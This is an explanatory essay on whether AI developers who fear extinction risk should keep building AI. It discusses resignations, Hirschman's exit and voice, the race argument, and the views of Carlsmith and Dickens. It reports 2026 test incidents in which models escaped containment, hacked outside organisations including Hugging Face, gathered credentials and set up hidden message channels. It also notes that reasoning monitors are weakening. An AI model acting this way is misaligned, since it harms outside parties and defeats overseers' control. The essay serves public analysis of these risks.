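# Should AI developers who warn of its dangers keep building it? Resignation, internal dissent and military work

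## The choice facing AI developers who fear their own technology

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of all three have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, yet their companies continue to build more powerful models. Many of their employees share this fear and still help build them. People inside the same company disagree about whether this can be right, either for the company or for an individual employee.

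Whether developers should keep building AI depends partly on their job. Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful, for example by inventing training methods or running the large computations that produce a new model. Safety work aims to make models controllable, honest or hard to misuse. Product work turns a trained model into something customers pay for, which brings in money to train the next one. Defence work adapts models for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

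These categories overlap a good deal. An engineer who trains a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and a better product. Testing is even harder to classify. Before a release, companies measure whether a model can break into computer systems, and they switch off some safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) called such tests a critical step in developing and releasing models, because staff who know a model's abilities can design suitable safeguards and then release it to customers. The person who runs the test is therefore doing safety work and also helping the company release its product. People who take safety jobs to avoid the rest of the business can expect their work to support it too.

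### The dangers that insiders describe

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) names three global threats from AI: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. Bengio is a computer scientist whose research helped to found the methods that AI companies now use.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Researchers use the term alignment for the underlying technical problem of making a model's behaviour match what people want. The most worried researchers expect models to improve their own successors until humans can no longer keep up. Misuse means that someone who intends harm, such as a terrorist or a ransomware gang, uses a model that does what they ask. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments use AI to escape the checks that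 everyone else places on them.

Military and surveillance uses raise some of the same fears, but the customer is usually a lawful government. Employees worry about weapons that select targets without a human decision and about states that use AI to watch whole populations. Both issues came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. A company can decline a military contract, and a worker can ask to stay off it. But the risk of losing control of AI comes from making models more powerful, whoever the customer is, so a researcher whose job is to do that has no single contract to refuse.

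The best-known evidence that company heads take the worst outcome seriously is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and a number of company founders and chief scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

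The organisers kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let each signatory see how many others were worried. Because it is so short, it gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. A signatory could support a halt to development, a licensing law, or simply more safety research at their own company. The statement is therefore good evidence that the heads of the leading companies regarded extinction as a risk worth naming in public, but weak evidence of what obligations they thought followed from that risk.

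### The containment incidents of 2026

In 2023 loss of control was mostly a forecast. Three years later there were cases to argue about.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To find answers to the test, the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced most of the activity to a research model built for internal use only, and called the episode a "warning shot". One of the AI agents (models working through a task step by step on their own) wrote in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went ahead. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some of its most advanced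 training runs. It also wrote that it must keep safeguards ahead of risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

OpenAI reported that an internal team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had set up an unauthorised channel for exchanging messages, and the tests resumed after some repairs. Some employees had part of the warning six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

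OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic and an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions stated that there was no connection. The models used no previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic found no sign that they were trying to cheat. Press accounts often treat the two companies' cases as one. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that both companies' models "had broken out of testing environments", which is accurate for OpenAI but imprecise for Anthropic.

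On that basis Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September it withdrew much of this assessment after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three more closely. It found "biased reasoning", meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers recreated the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how closely the simulation reflects real conditions. Its checks before release had not revealed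 a problem this severe.

A mistaken internet connection cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too.

Security specialists tend to say that this should somewhat change the mind of someone who doubted the 2023 statement, mainly about security. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quoted Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as generally security incidents and thinks better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that oversight and foresight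 can prevent such incidents.

That seems a fair reading of Anthropic's cases, where a sealed network would have prevented the harm. It fits OpenAI's less well, because there the models got past the seal. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is about the closest the public record comes to the behaviour predicted by people who fear loss of control. Still, the aim was only to pass a test, and the effort did not raise the score. Predicting human extinction from this behaviour requires further assumptions, chiefly that models will become far more capable and that the methods for controlling them will lag behind, both of which many insiders accept.

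### What a worried employee can do

An employee who does hold them has roughly six courses open.

| Course | Keeps the job | Who hears the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes | Nobody |
| Private objection | Yes | Managers and colleagues |
| Public warning while staying | Yes | Everyone |
| Selective refusal: declining a particular project or use | Yes | Managers, and whoever takes over the work |
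| Quiet departure | No | Few people outside the company |
| Public resignation | No | Everyone |

People combine these options, or move from one to another over time. The same belief can also lead to different choices. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public accusation. Evan Hubinger, who helps to lead alignment research there, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but he stayed. Where a person goes after leaving also matters. In 2021, a group of people who had quit OpenAI started Anthropic as a competitor.

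Silence, private objection and quiet departure leave almost no public trace, so any record of what dissent has achieved will overrepresent people who spoke publicly.

The standard theory of such choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication, and noted that a person can use both. Quiet departure is exit, while private objection and public warning are voice. A public resignation combines the two, and selective refusal is exit from a single project, usually with an explanation. Silence is neither, so later writers on employment added a category for it, which some call neglect.

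Exit shows managers that something is wrong, and voice can also show them what the problem is. But exit can weaken voice, as in Hirschman's example of a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and they would also have complained most precisely about what had gone wrong, so the school loses its best critics and carries on as before. Hirschman saw the same thing in Latin American politics, where rulers encouraged their opponents to go into exile because they would cause less trouble abroad. If the employees most worried about safety are the first to leave an AI company, it may face less internal dissent without improving its policies.

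But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave than to someone who will complain and stay whatever happens. Hirschman reconciled the two claims by arguing that easy exit makes people less willing to use voice but makes their voice more effective when they do. The threat of leaving works only if managers believe it and the company needs the person. A researcher with rare skills and offers from elsewhere meets both conditions more easily than a new recruit.

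Loyalty, in this theory, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment. Unless it is blind, it gives them a motive to fight for the organisation and gives voice time to work. In employment, loyalty can instead suppress voice, because managers may treat critics as disloyal and loyal staff then keep quiet. Hirschman revised part of the theory in 1993, when he examined how exit had set off voice in East Germany in 1989. Mass emigration there had driven people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand reform. A resignation might likewise prompt the colleagues left behind to speak up.

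The fit with AI is imperfect because an employee who leaves a frontier AI company that may cause a global catastrophe remains just as exposed to the catastrophe, whereas a customer who gives up a bad product is rid of it. Hirschman noticed a trap in organisations whose failures harm outsiders as well as members. The worse things become, the more firmly a member may believe in staying to prevent something even worse. That belief can be true, but a person can go on holding it however badly things turn out.

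### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about this choice tend to shift between whether a company should exist, whether a given person should work there, and whether a given project is acceptable. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI should exist depends on what the world would be like without it, including what its rivals would do and how much its safety research helps. Someone can think the world would be better off without the company and still think a person who tests its models for dangerous behaviour is right to work there, given that the company does exist.

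Whether someone should take or keep a job at an AI company depends on individual circumstances, including the kind of work, who would otherwise do it, what else the person could do, and how the job will affect their judgement. An engineer might admire the company and still conclude that speeding up its training runs is the wrong way to spend the next five years.

Whether a project is acceptable is a separate question from whether the company is. Staff who are content with their employer and their own role may still refuse to adapt a model to choose military targets. And a harmless project, such as a tool for reading medical scans, doesn't show that the company building it should exist.

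This confusion affects the argument over the 2026 incidents. Dinaburg's advice about security practice concerns a project, a hacking test that has to be run without letting the hacker out. Coxon's accusation was against the companies. Coxon told an interviewer that the incidents had helped prompt the decision to speak out but that the problem was broader. Sealing every test environment would give Dinaburg much of what he asked for, but it would not resolve Coxon's complaint.

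## Is it inconsistent to warn of catastrophe and keep building?

Coxon's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI also amounts to an argument against working for them. Set out in steps, it has three premises:

1. Developing this technology carries a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people who have not consented to it.
3. Working at a frontier AI company helps to impose it.

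It follows that the work is wrong.

Calling something dangerous while making it is not in itself contradictory. Explosives manufacturers, for example, do both. The problem arises when someone accepts all three premises of the argument and keeps building. Insiders who stay must either reject a premise or think that something else outweighs the argument, but few say which.

Being inconsistent is also different from doing wrong. Whether the work is wrong depends on how dangerous AI actually is, but whether an employee is consistent depends on how dangerous they think it is. A sceptic who puts the risk near zero can build AI consistently and still be doing something terrible. An employee who puts the risk at 10% can't defend their own consistency by citing the sceptic's estimate.

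### What serving employees have said

When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to find one. The estimate of more than 10% within a decade did not refer to the models now on sale. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger stressed those pose little risk and that the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), had already judged most models of the time "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and explained why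 later ones remained very worrying.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, answered Coxon in a personal capacity. Marks gave two reasons why developers continue despite the risk: commercial incentives, and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Only the second reason could justify continuing. Marks wrote that existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. "Insofar as there is a plan", Marks wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks works on safety in the hope of making extinction less likely, and reported that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down".

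Two days before Coxon left, OpenAI's chief scientist warned in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing anything down. The strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he warned that this defensive need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

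All of these are personal judgements. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautioned that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements, and that many serious researchers give far lower ones. Hubinger's figure is not eccentric, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Some informed people reject the premise. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who worries about cyberattacks and disinformation, knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects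 it*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop".

The argument would still hold for an employee who thinks Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths.

Saying that today's models are safe does not help much either, because they are steps towards the systems that Hubinger fears. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI deliberately aims its research at recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", another term for recursive self-improvement.

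### Are the warnings marketing?

If the insiders did not believe their own warnings, they would be dishonest rather than inconsistent. Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, which raises their valuations, and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. The British politician Darren Jones mentioned talk of "marketing hype" in a letter calling for a treaty on superintelligence, and argued that governments should step in whether or not the warnings were hype.

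Anthropic's prospectus could add to this suspicion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in rival SpaceX's, which ran to more than 250 pages. In a letter to shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A cynical reader could take this as a sales pitch that investors should buy the careful company because the danger is enormous.

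But US law requires a company that sells shares to disclose its risks, so a long list of them shows very little about what its founders believe. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the company played the danger down to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the prospectus is evidence against the cynic's view that the founders talk about extinction to sell shares.

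The history of the idea is better evidence. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the theory of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because researchers were voicing these concerns decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In the same testimony, recorded by openparliament.ca, he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Individual behaviour also suggests that the concerns are sincere. Coxon left two months before a grant of Anthropic shares would have vested. Axios reporters who had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies found them increasingly frightened in private, though the reporters conceded that outsiders cannot validate such vague warnings. The warnings also carry a commercial risk. After Coxon's post, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called for a pause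 in Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated the claims.

The researchers are therefore very probably sincere. They could still be wrong, and a company can profit from a warning that its staff believe. The suspicion is more plausible about corporate publicity than about the views of Hubinger or Marks.

### Cal Newport's criticism

The computer scientist Cal Newport, who doesn't believe that today's kind of AI can end the world, wrote the angriest reply to the two Anthropic researchers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused them of announcing that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably can't avoid setting it off by accident, and that they have no interest in stopping.

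Newport then described an AI agent as just an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely every day. Newport cited an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records from coding agents that found no high-severity incidents. The agents behind the 2026 hacking incidents, by contrast, had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few or no checks on what they could execute, and they ran for very long periods, sometimes days, with no human watching.

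Newport argued that if only that narrow type is dangerous, the companies can stop making it more powerful with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He therefore looked for a motive other than money and suggested, explicitly as a guess, an ideology of technological salvation in which people like Altman and Amodei hope to summon a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. He backed a boycott of the two companies' consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport added that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and gave the Hugging Face attack as his example.

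Parts of this are unfair. Marks had signed a public letter asking for ways to slow development, which is hard to reconcile with having "no interest in stopping". Newport also gave no figures for his claim about revenue, which is very different from what Anthropic tells investors. According to Mowshowitz, the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Customers also pay for agents that can work alone for a long time, so the dangerous features are harder to separate from the profitable ones than Newport suggests.

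His central point still holds after these corrections, and Pachocki's essay supports it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but gives priority to recursive self-improvement and to automating alignment research. So the direction of the work is partly a choice. Someone who fears self-improving AI and chooses to pursue it owes the public a better explanation than someone who sells a coding assistant. Newport's argument also doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction, because it is based on recklessness that has already done damage.

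### Consent to a shared risk

Taken literally, the premise about consent would forbid much of modern life. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death they never agreed to, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden, so it doesn't give each person a veto. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this test because pedestrians also ride in cars and ambulances, eat food delivered by lorry, and impose much the same risk on others when they drive. The test is stricter than weighing total harms against total benefits across society, because a large gain to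 other people does not make up for a net loss to the person at risk.

AI developers promise gains for everyone, and Pachocki wrote of new therapies and broad material abundance. A person with a fatal illness might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for a cure. But developers could build superintelligence later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argued that even an entirely selfish person who cares only about the near future would probably do better if developers delayed it by at least a few years to learn how to make it safe. If he is right, the present pace fails Hansson's test even for many of the people who stand to gain from AI.

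The fairness condition looks even harder to meet. Drivers impose risks on one another, but a few thousand employees impose this risk on eight billion people who cannot opt out or impose a similar risk in return. The employees and shareholders also get a larger share of the profits than of the danger, and nobody would be left to compensate if humanity went extinct.

Governments often accept risks on their citizens' behalf, as when they license aircraft or medicines. Pachocki wants them to do something similar for AI by setting safety standards that a company must meet before it continues building. Without such standards, the companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves. Even under a strict American licence, most of the people at risk would have no say, because they live elsewhere and have no vote in the United States.

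Many insiders do not dispute any of this. Coxon objected that private companies should not make this decision alone, and Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, agrees.

### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where much of his research was on whether AI systems might take power from humans. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to help Anthropic write the document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have.

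Carlsmith concedes most of the charge in his essay. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself might well cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every current attempt to build superintelligence. The best plan he knows amounts to getting lucky, or getting AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to solve alignment very quickly. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

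Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study the most powerful models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour and press for regulation, and he expects these benefits to outweigh its part in speeding up the race. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He says he is less sure than he would like, partly because the company's staff might be doing something more useful in that world.

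Carlsmith also argues that the job could be right even if the company does more harm than good. A new employee will usually strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, but one person's work can push in the other direction, and Carlsmith thinks the work of safety researchers such as Hubinger does. This leaves open whether a person may work inside a harmful institution at all, however good the results. On that question he relies on what he calls a reasonably strong intuition that some of the people he knows are right to do it. This is the weakest step in the essay, because critics dispute exactly that, and a favourable impression of colleagues is poor evidence against them.

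The disagreement arises because the premise that working at the company "helps to impose" the risk could mean either that it contributes to a dangerous project or that it increases the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 12% without Anthropic and 11% with it. Anthropic would then be taking part in a project that may kill everyone while making everyone slightly safer. If the figures were reversed, it would be adding a percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. Nobody knows whether Anthropic actually raises or lowers the risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part at all will condemn the company in both cases. Carlsmith cares mainly about whether the total risk goes up or down, so he can accept that the technology is dangerous and that nobody consented, and still join.

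Only some of this reasoning applies to other employees. Carlsmith defends a job meant to make Claude safer, and an engineer whose work makes models more powerful would need a different argument. Even for his own role, he takes seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey such a document, however well written. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business, yet some of the actions he hopes for, such as supporting a pause, could have that effect.

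### Stopping together and stopping alone

Pachocki does not think that greatly accelerating AI research is "the right collective action" for researchers. OpenAI still pursues recursive self-improvement, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Anthropic takes a similar position. Its spokesperson said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace releases together. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own.

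A person can coherently want every AI company to stop, but want Anthropic to continue if the others do. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if every company stops for long enough to make the technology safe, 11% if they all continue, and 12% if only Anthropic stops. Someone who accepted those figures would want everyone to stop, but would still want Anthropic to continue if the others did. Similarly, people who favour higher taxes are not hypocrites for not voluntarily paying extra.

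The comparison with taxes is limited, however, because someone who sends no cheque only fails to help, while an engineer who trains a stronger model adds to the danger. Wanting a general halt does not excuse that. The work is excusable only if the careful company lowers the total risk. If it doesn't, the engineer should stop, even if the company's rivals continue.

Carlsmith considers a subtler objection, that each company should follow the rule it would want every company to follow. If nobody ought to be racing, that rule would require each company to stop. He replies that some competitors intend to continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not make them hold back. This reply is sound if it describes the rivals correctly, but it is much weaker between two companies that both say they want to slow down, since each may be continuing only because the other is. Such a company could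 promise to stop if named rivals did, on terms that outsiders can verify.

The position becomes an excuse when it has no effect on what a person or company does. OpenAI's record is mixed. It delayed some advanced training runs after the Hugging Face incident, which shows that a company can slow down alone for a while. But *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that on the day of Pachocki's warning, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Nine days earlier, according to Nolan, it had started to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz praised Pachocki's essay but observed that OpenAI's default plan is still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. Some employees have asked for more, though. In July 2026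 more than a thousand of them, at several companies, signed the letter that Marks supported, which urged the US government to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Even a sincere fear of reckless competitors justifies moving only fast enough to keep up with them. That fear gives a leading company no reason to widen its lead as fast as it can, unless the company plans to spend the extra time on safety. Carlsmith warns of a worse version of the argument from competition, in which people say that others will build AI anyway when they really want to be part of the action.

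Someone with a principled reason to keep building should also be able to say what would make them stop. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed", and Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Neither said what evidence would show that the time had come. Anthropic used to have a commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen safeguards. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, the company dropped a part that had bound it to act even if other developers did not.

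## The argument that a less careful company would build it anyway

The only justification Carlsmith accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. Anthropic defends its existence in much the same way. The race argument is that a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful companies will build it regardless, and the world is safer with the careful one among the leaders. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quoted to mock it.

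### Why Anthropic's founders started a rival to OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left in late 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. Some of them had helped start the competition that later worried them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits members of the founding team with working out "scaling laws" in 2019, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase its size and training data. The same team led the work on GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model.

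People with these fears could have opened a research institute or campaigned for regulation, but Anthropic's founders wanted to train frontier models themselves, mainly because they believed safety research required it. Many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic thought that would take experiments on them.

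Anthropic acknowledged that careful researchers who train frontier models may speed up the technology they fear. But researchers who stay too far behind end up studying obsolete systems. Anthropic's early compromise was to stay near the frontier without setting the pace of public progress. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research.

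By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and its emphasis had changed. That June, its *When AI builds itself* argued that an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would do little more than change who was in the lead. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

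In November, Amodei gave a more general defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that AI development is therefore not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. When many developers can build powerful AI, on this view, it matters enormously how each one does it.

The 2023 argument and the 2026 argument justify different behaviour. Under the first, safety researchers need a frontier model to study, but their employer does not have to be ahead of its competitors. Under the second, a careful company has to lead or at least stay level to stop a reckless one from building powerful AI first, and that means spending heavily on capabilities work.

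### What has to be true

The race argument depends on four assumptions:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the careful company builds it.
2. The company really is more careful than the rivals that would take its place.
3. Being at the front lets it use that care to reduce the risk.
4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit.

The software researcher Andy Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it skipped some of the hardest parts. In his notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, he objected that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would resist them. He also wrote that Anthropic had not discussed how its actions would affect other companies, or whether they would take any notice of its published safety research.

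In an invented example with two competing companies, catastrophe is 10% likely if the careful one leads and 20% likely if its less careful rival does. If the careful company leaves the race, the rival leads and the risk is 20%. If it stays, it has an even chance of leading, which would give an average risk of 15%. But its presence also makes both companies hurry, which adds *d* percentage points. Staying therefore carries a risk of 15 + *d*, and the company should stay only if *d* is below 5. If *d* is higher, the company increases the risk by competing, even though it is twice as safe as its rival.

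So far, leaving only hands the lead to the rival. Suppose it might also shock governments and the rival into a coordinated slowdown that cuts the risk to 4%, and call the probability of this *q*. The risk from leaving is then

4*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 16*q*.

If haste adds two percentage points, staying carries a risk of 17%. Leaving is better when 16*q* is greater than 3, or when *q* is above about 19%.

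Nobody has measured *d* or *q* for any real company, but there is some evidence about haste at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test where Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A company that automates its own research this quickly gives its rivals a strong reason to do the same. How much of *d* it is responsible for depends on how soon they would have done so anyway.

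### How much is a lead worth?

Gary Marcus has objected that arriving first matters little if rivals follow soon. If the rival in the example follows so closely that half the benefit of careful leadership disappears, the risk when the careful company leads is 15%. Staying then carries a risk of 17.5 + *d* percent, and the break-even point for haste falls from 5 points to 2.5. If haste adds two points, leaving is the better choice if it has more than about a 3% chance of causing the slowdown.

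The leading American companies do have rivals behind them. Chinese developers such as Moonshot release strong open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers can't withdraw them or enforce safeguards.

Such competition only partly supports the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. Followers learn from leaders, so Moonshot's progress so far doesn't show how fast it would move if the companies ahead of it stopped. Competition also supports Marcus, because the closer the rivals are, the less a careful company gains by being first. A defender of the race argument who cites close competition to show that someone else will probably build the technology also has to address this smaller gain.

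Still, a short lead can be useful. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in 2026 and set up Project Glasswing, which used the model to search the world's most important systems for security flaws. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical. A few months' head start gives defenders time to repair such flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, although Anthropic noted that patching had already become the bottleneck. A lead helps more against misuse than against loss of control, because a rival's badly trained model would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

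Someone raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a reply to the company's June essay. They argued that a careful company matters only if alignment is hard enough that a careless developer would fail but a careful one would succeed. If a sufficiently clever AI can solve alignment, whichever company leads will use one to do it, because even an unscrupulous company doesn't want to lose control of its own product. If the problem is very hard, any company would fail, so it doesn't matter which one leads.

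Anthropic's own account in *Core views on AI safety* fits this fairly well. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient and what the company does matters much less. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm". Anthropic expects its safety methods to make the main difference only in the intermediate scenario. I think that scenario is likely enough to take seriously, but Anthropic also committed to acting as though the pessimistic one might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

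### Michael Dickens's case for shutting down

The writer Michael Dickens thinks a company could achieve far more by leaving the race than the race argument implies. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, he proposes that one of the leading companies, no matter which, should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. He doubts that governments would ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it declared its own product a threat to human survival. At least three AI companies have suggested that they might slow down if the others did, and a closure would show them that one company was willing to go first.

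Dickens thinks a closure has a better chance of working than racing ahead with some safety research on the side, though he doesn't expect it to produce international cooperation or good regulation by itself. He also thinks the lost research would be a small loss, because company safety work does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A company that disagreed could stop building new models and spend its remaining money on safety research and on coordination with its rivals. Much of that research could use existing models, and the company could negotiate access to other developers' new ones. This answers the 2023 case for Anthropic better than the 2026 one, because researchers would still have models to study but the company's rivals would be ahead.

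Readers of the essay raised practical objections to closing the company. One imagined an unscrupulous chief executive telling investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, but that his own company had a new safety technique and they should invest now. Others expected the public to conclude that the company was losing and wanted an excuse. The US government might also demand the company's models, chips and research and pass them to another developer, although a second reader thought there was about an even chance that it wouldn't.

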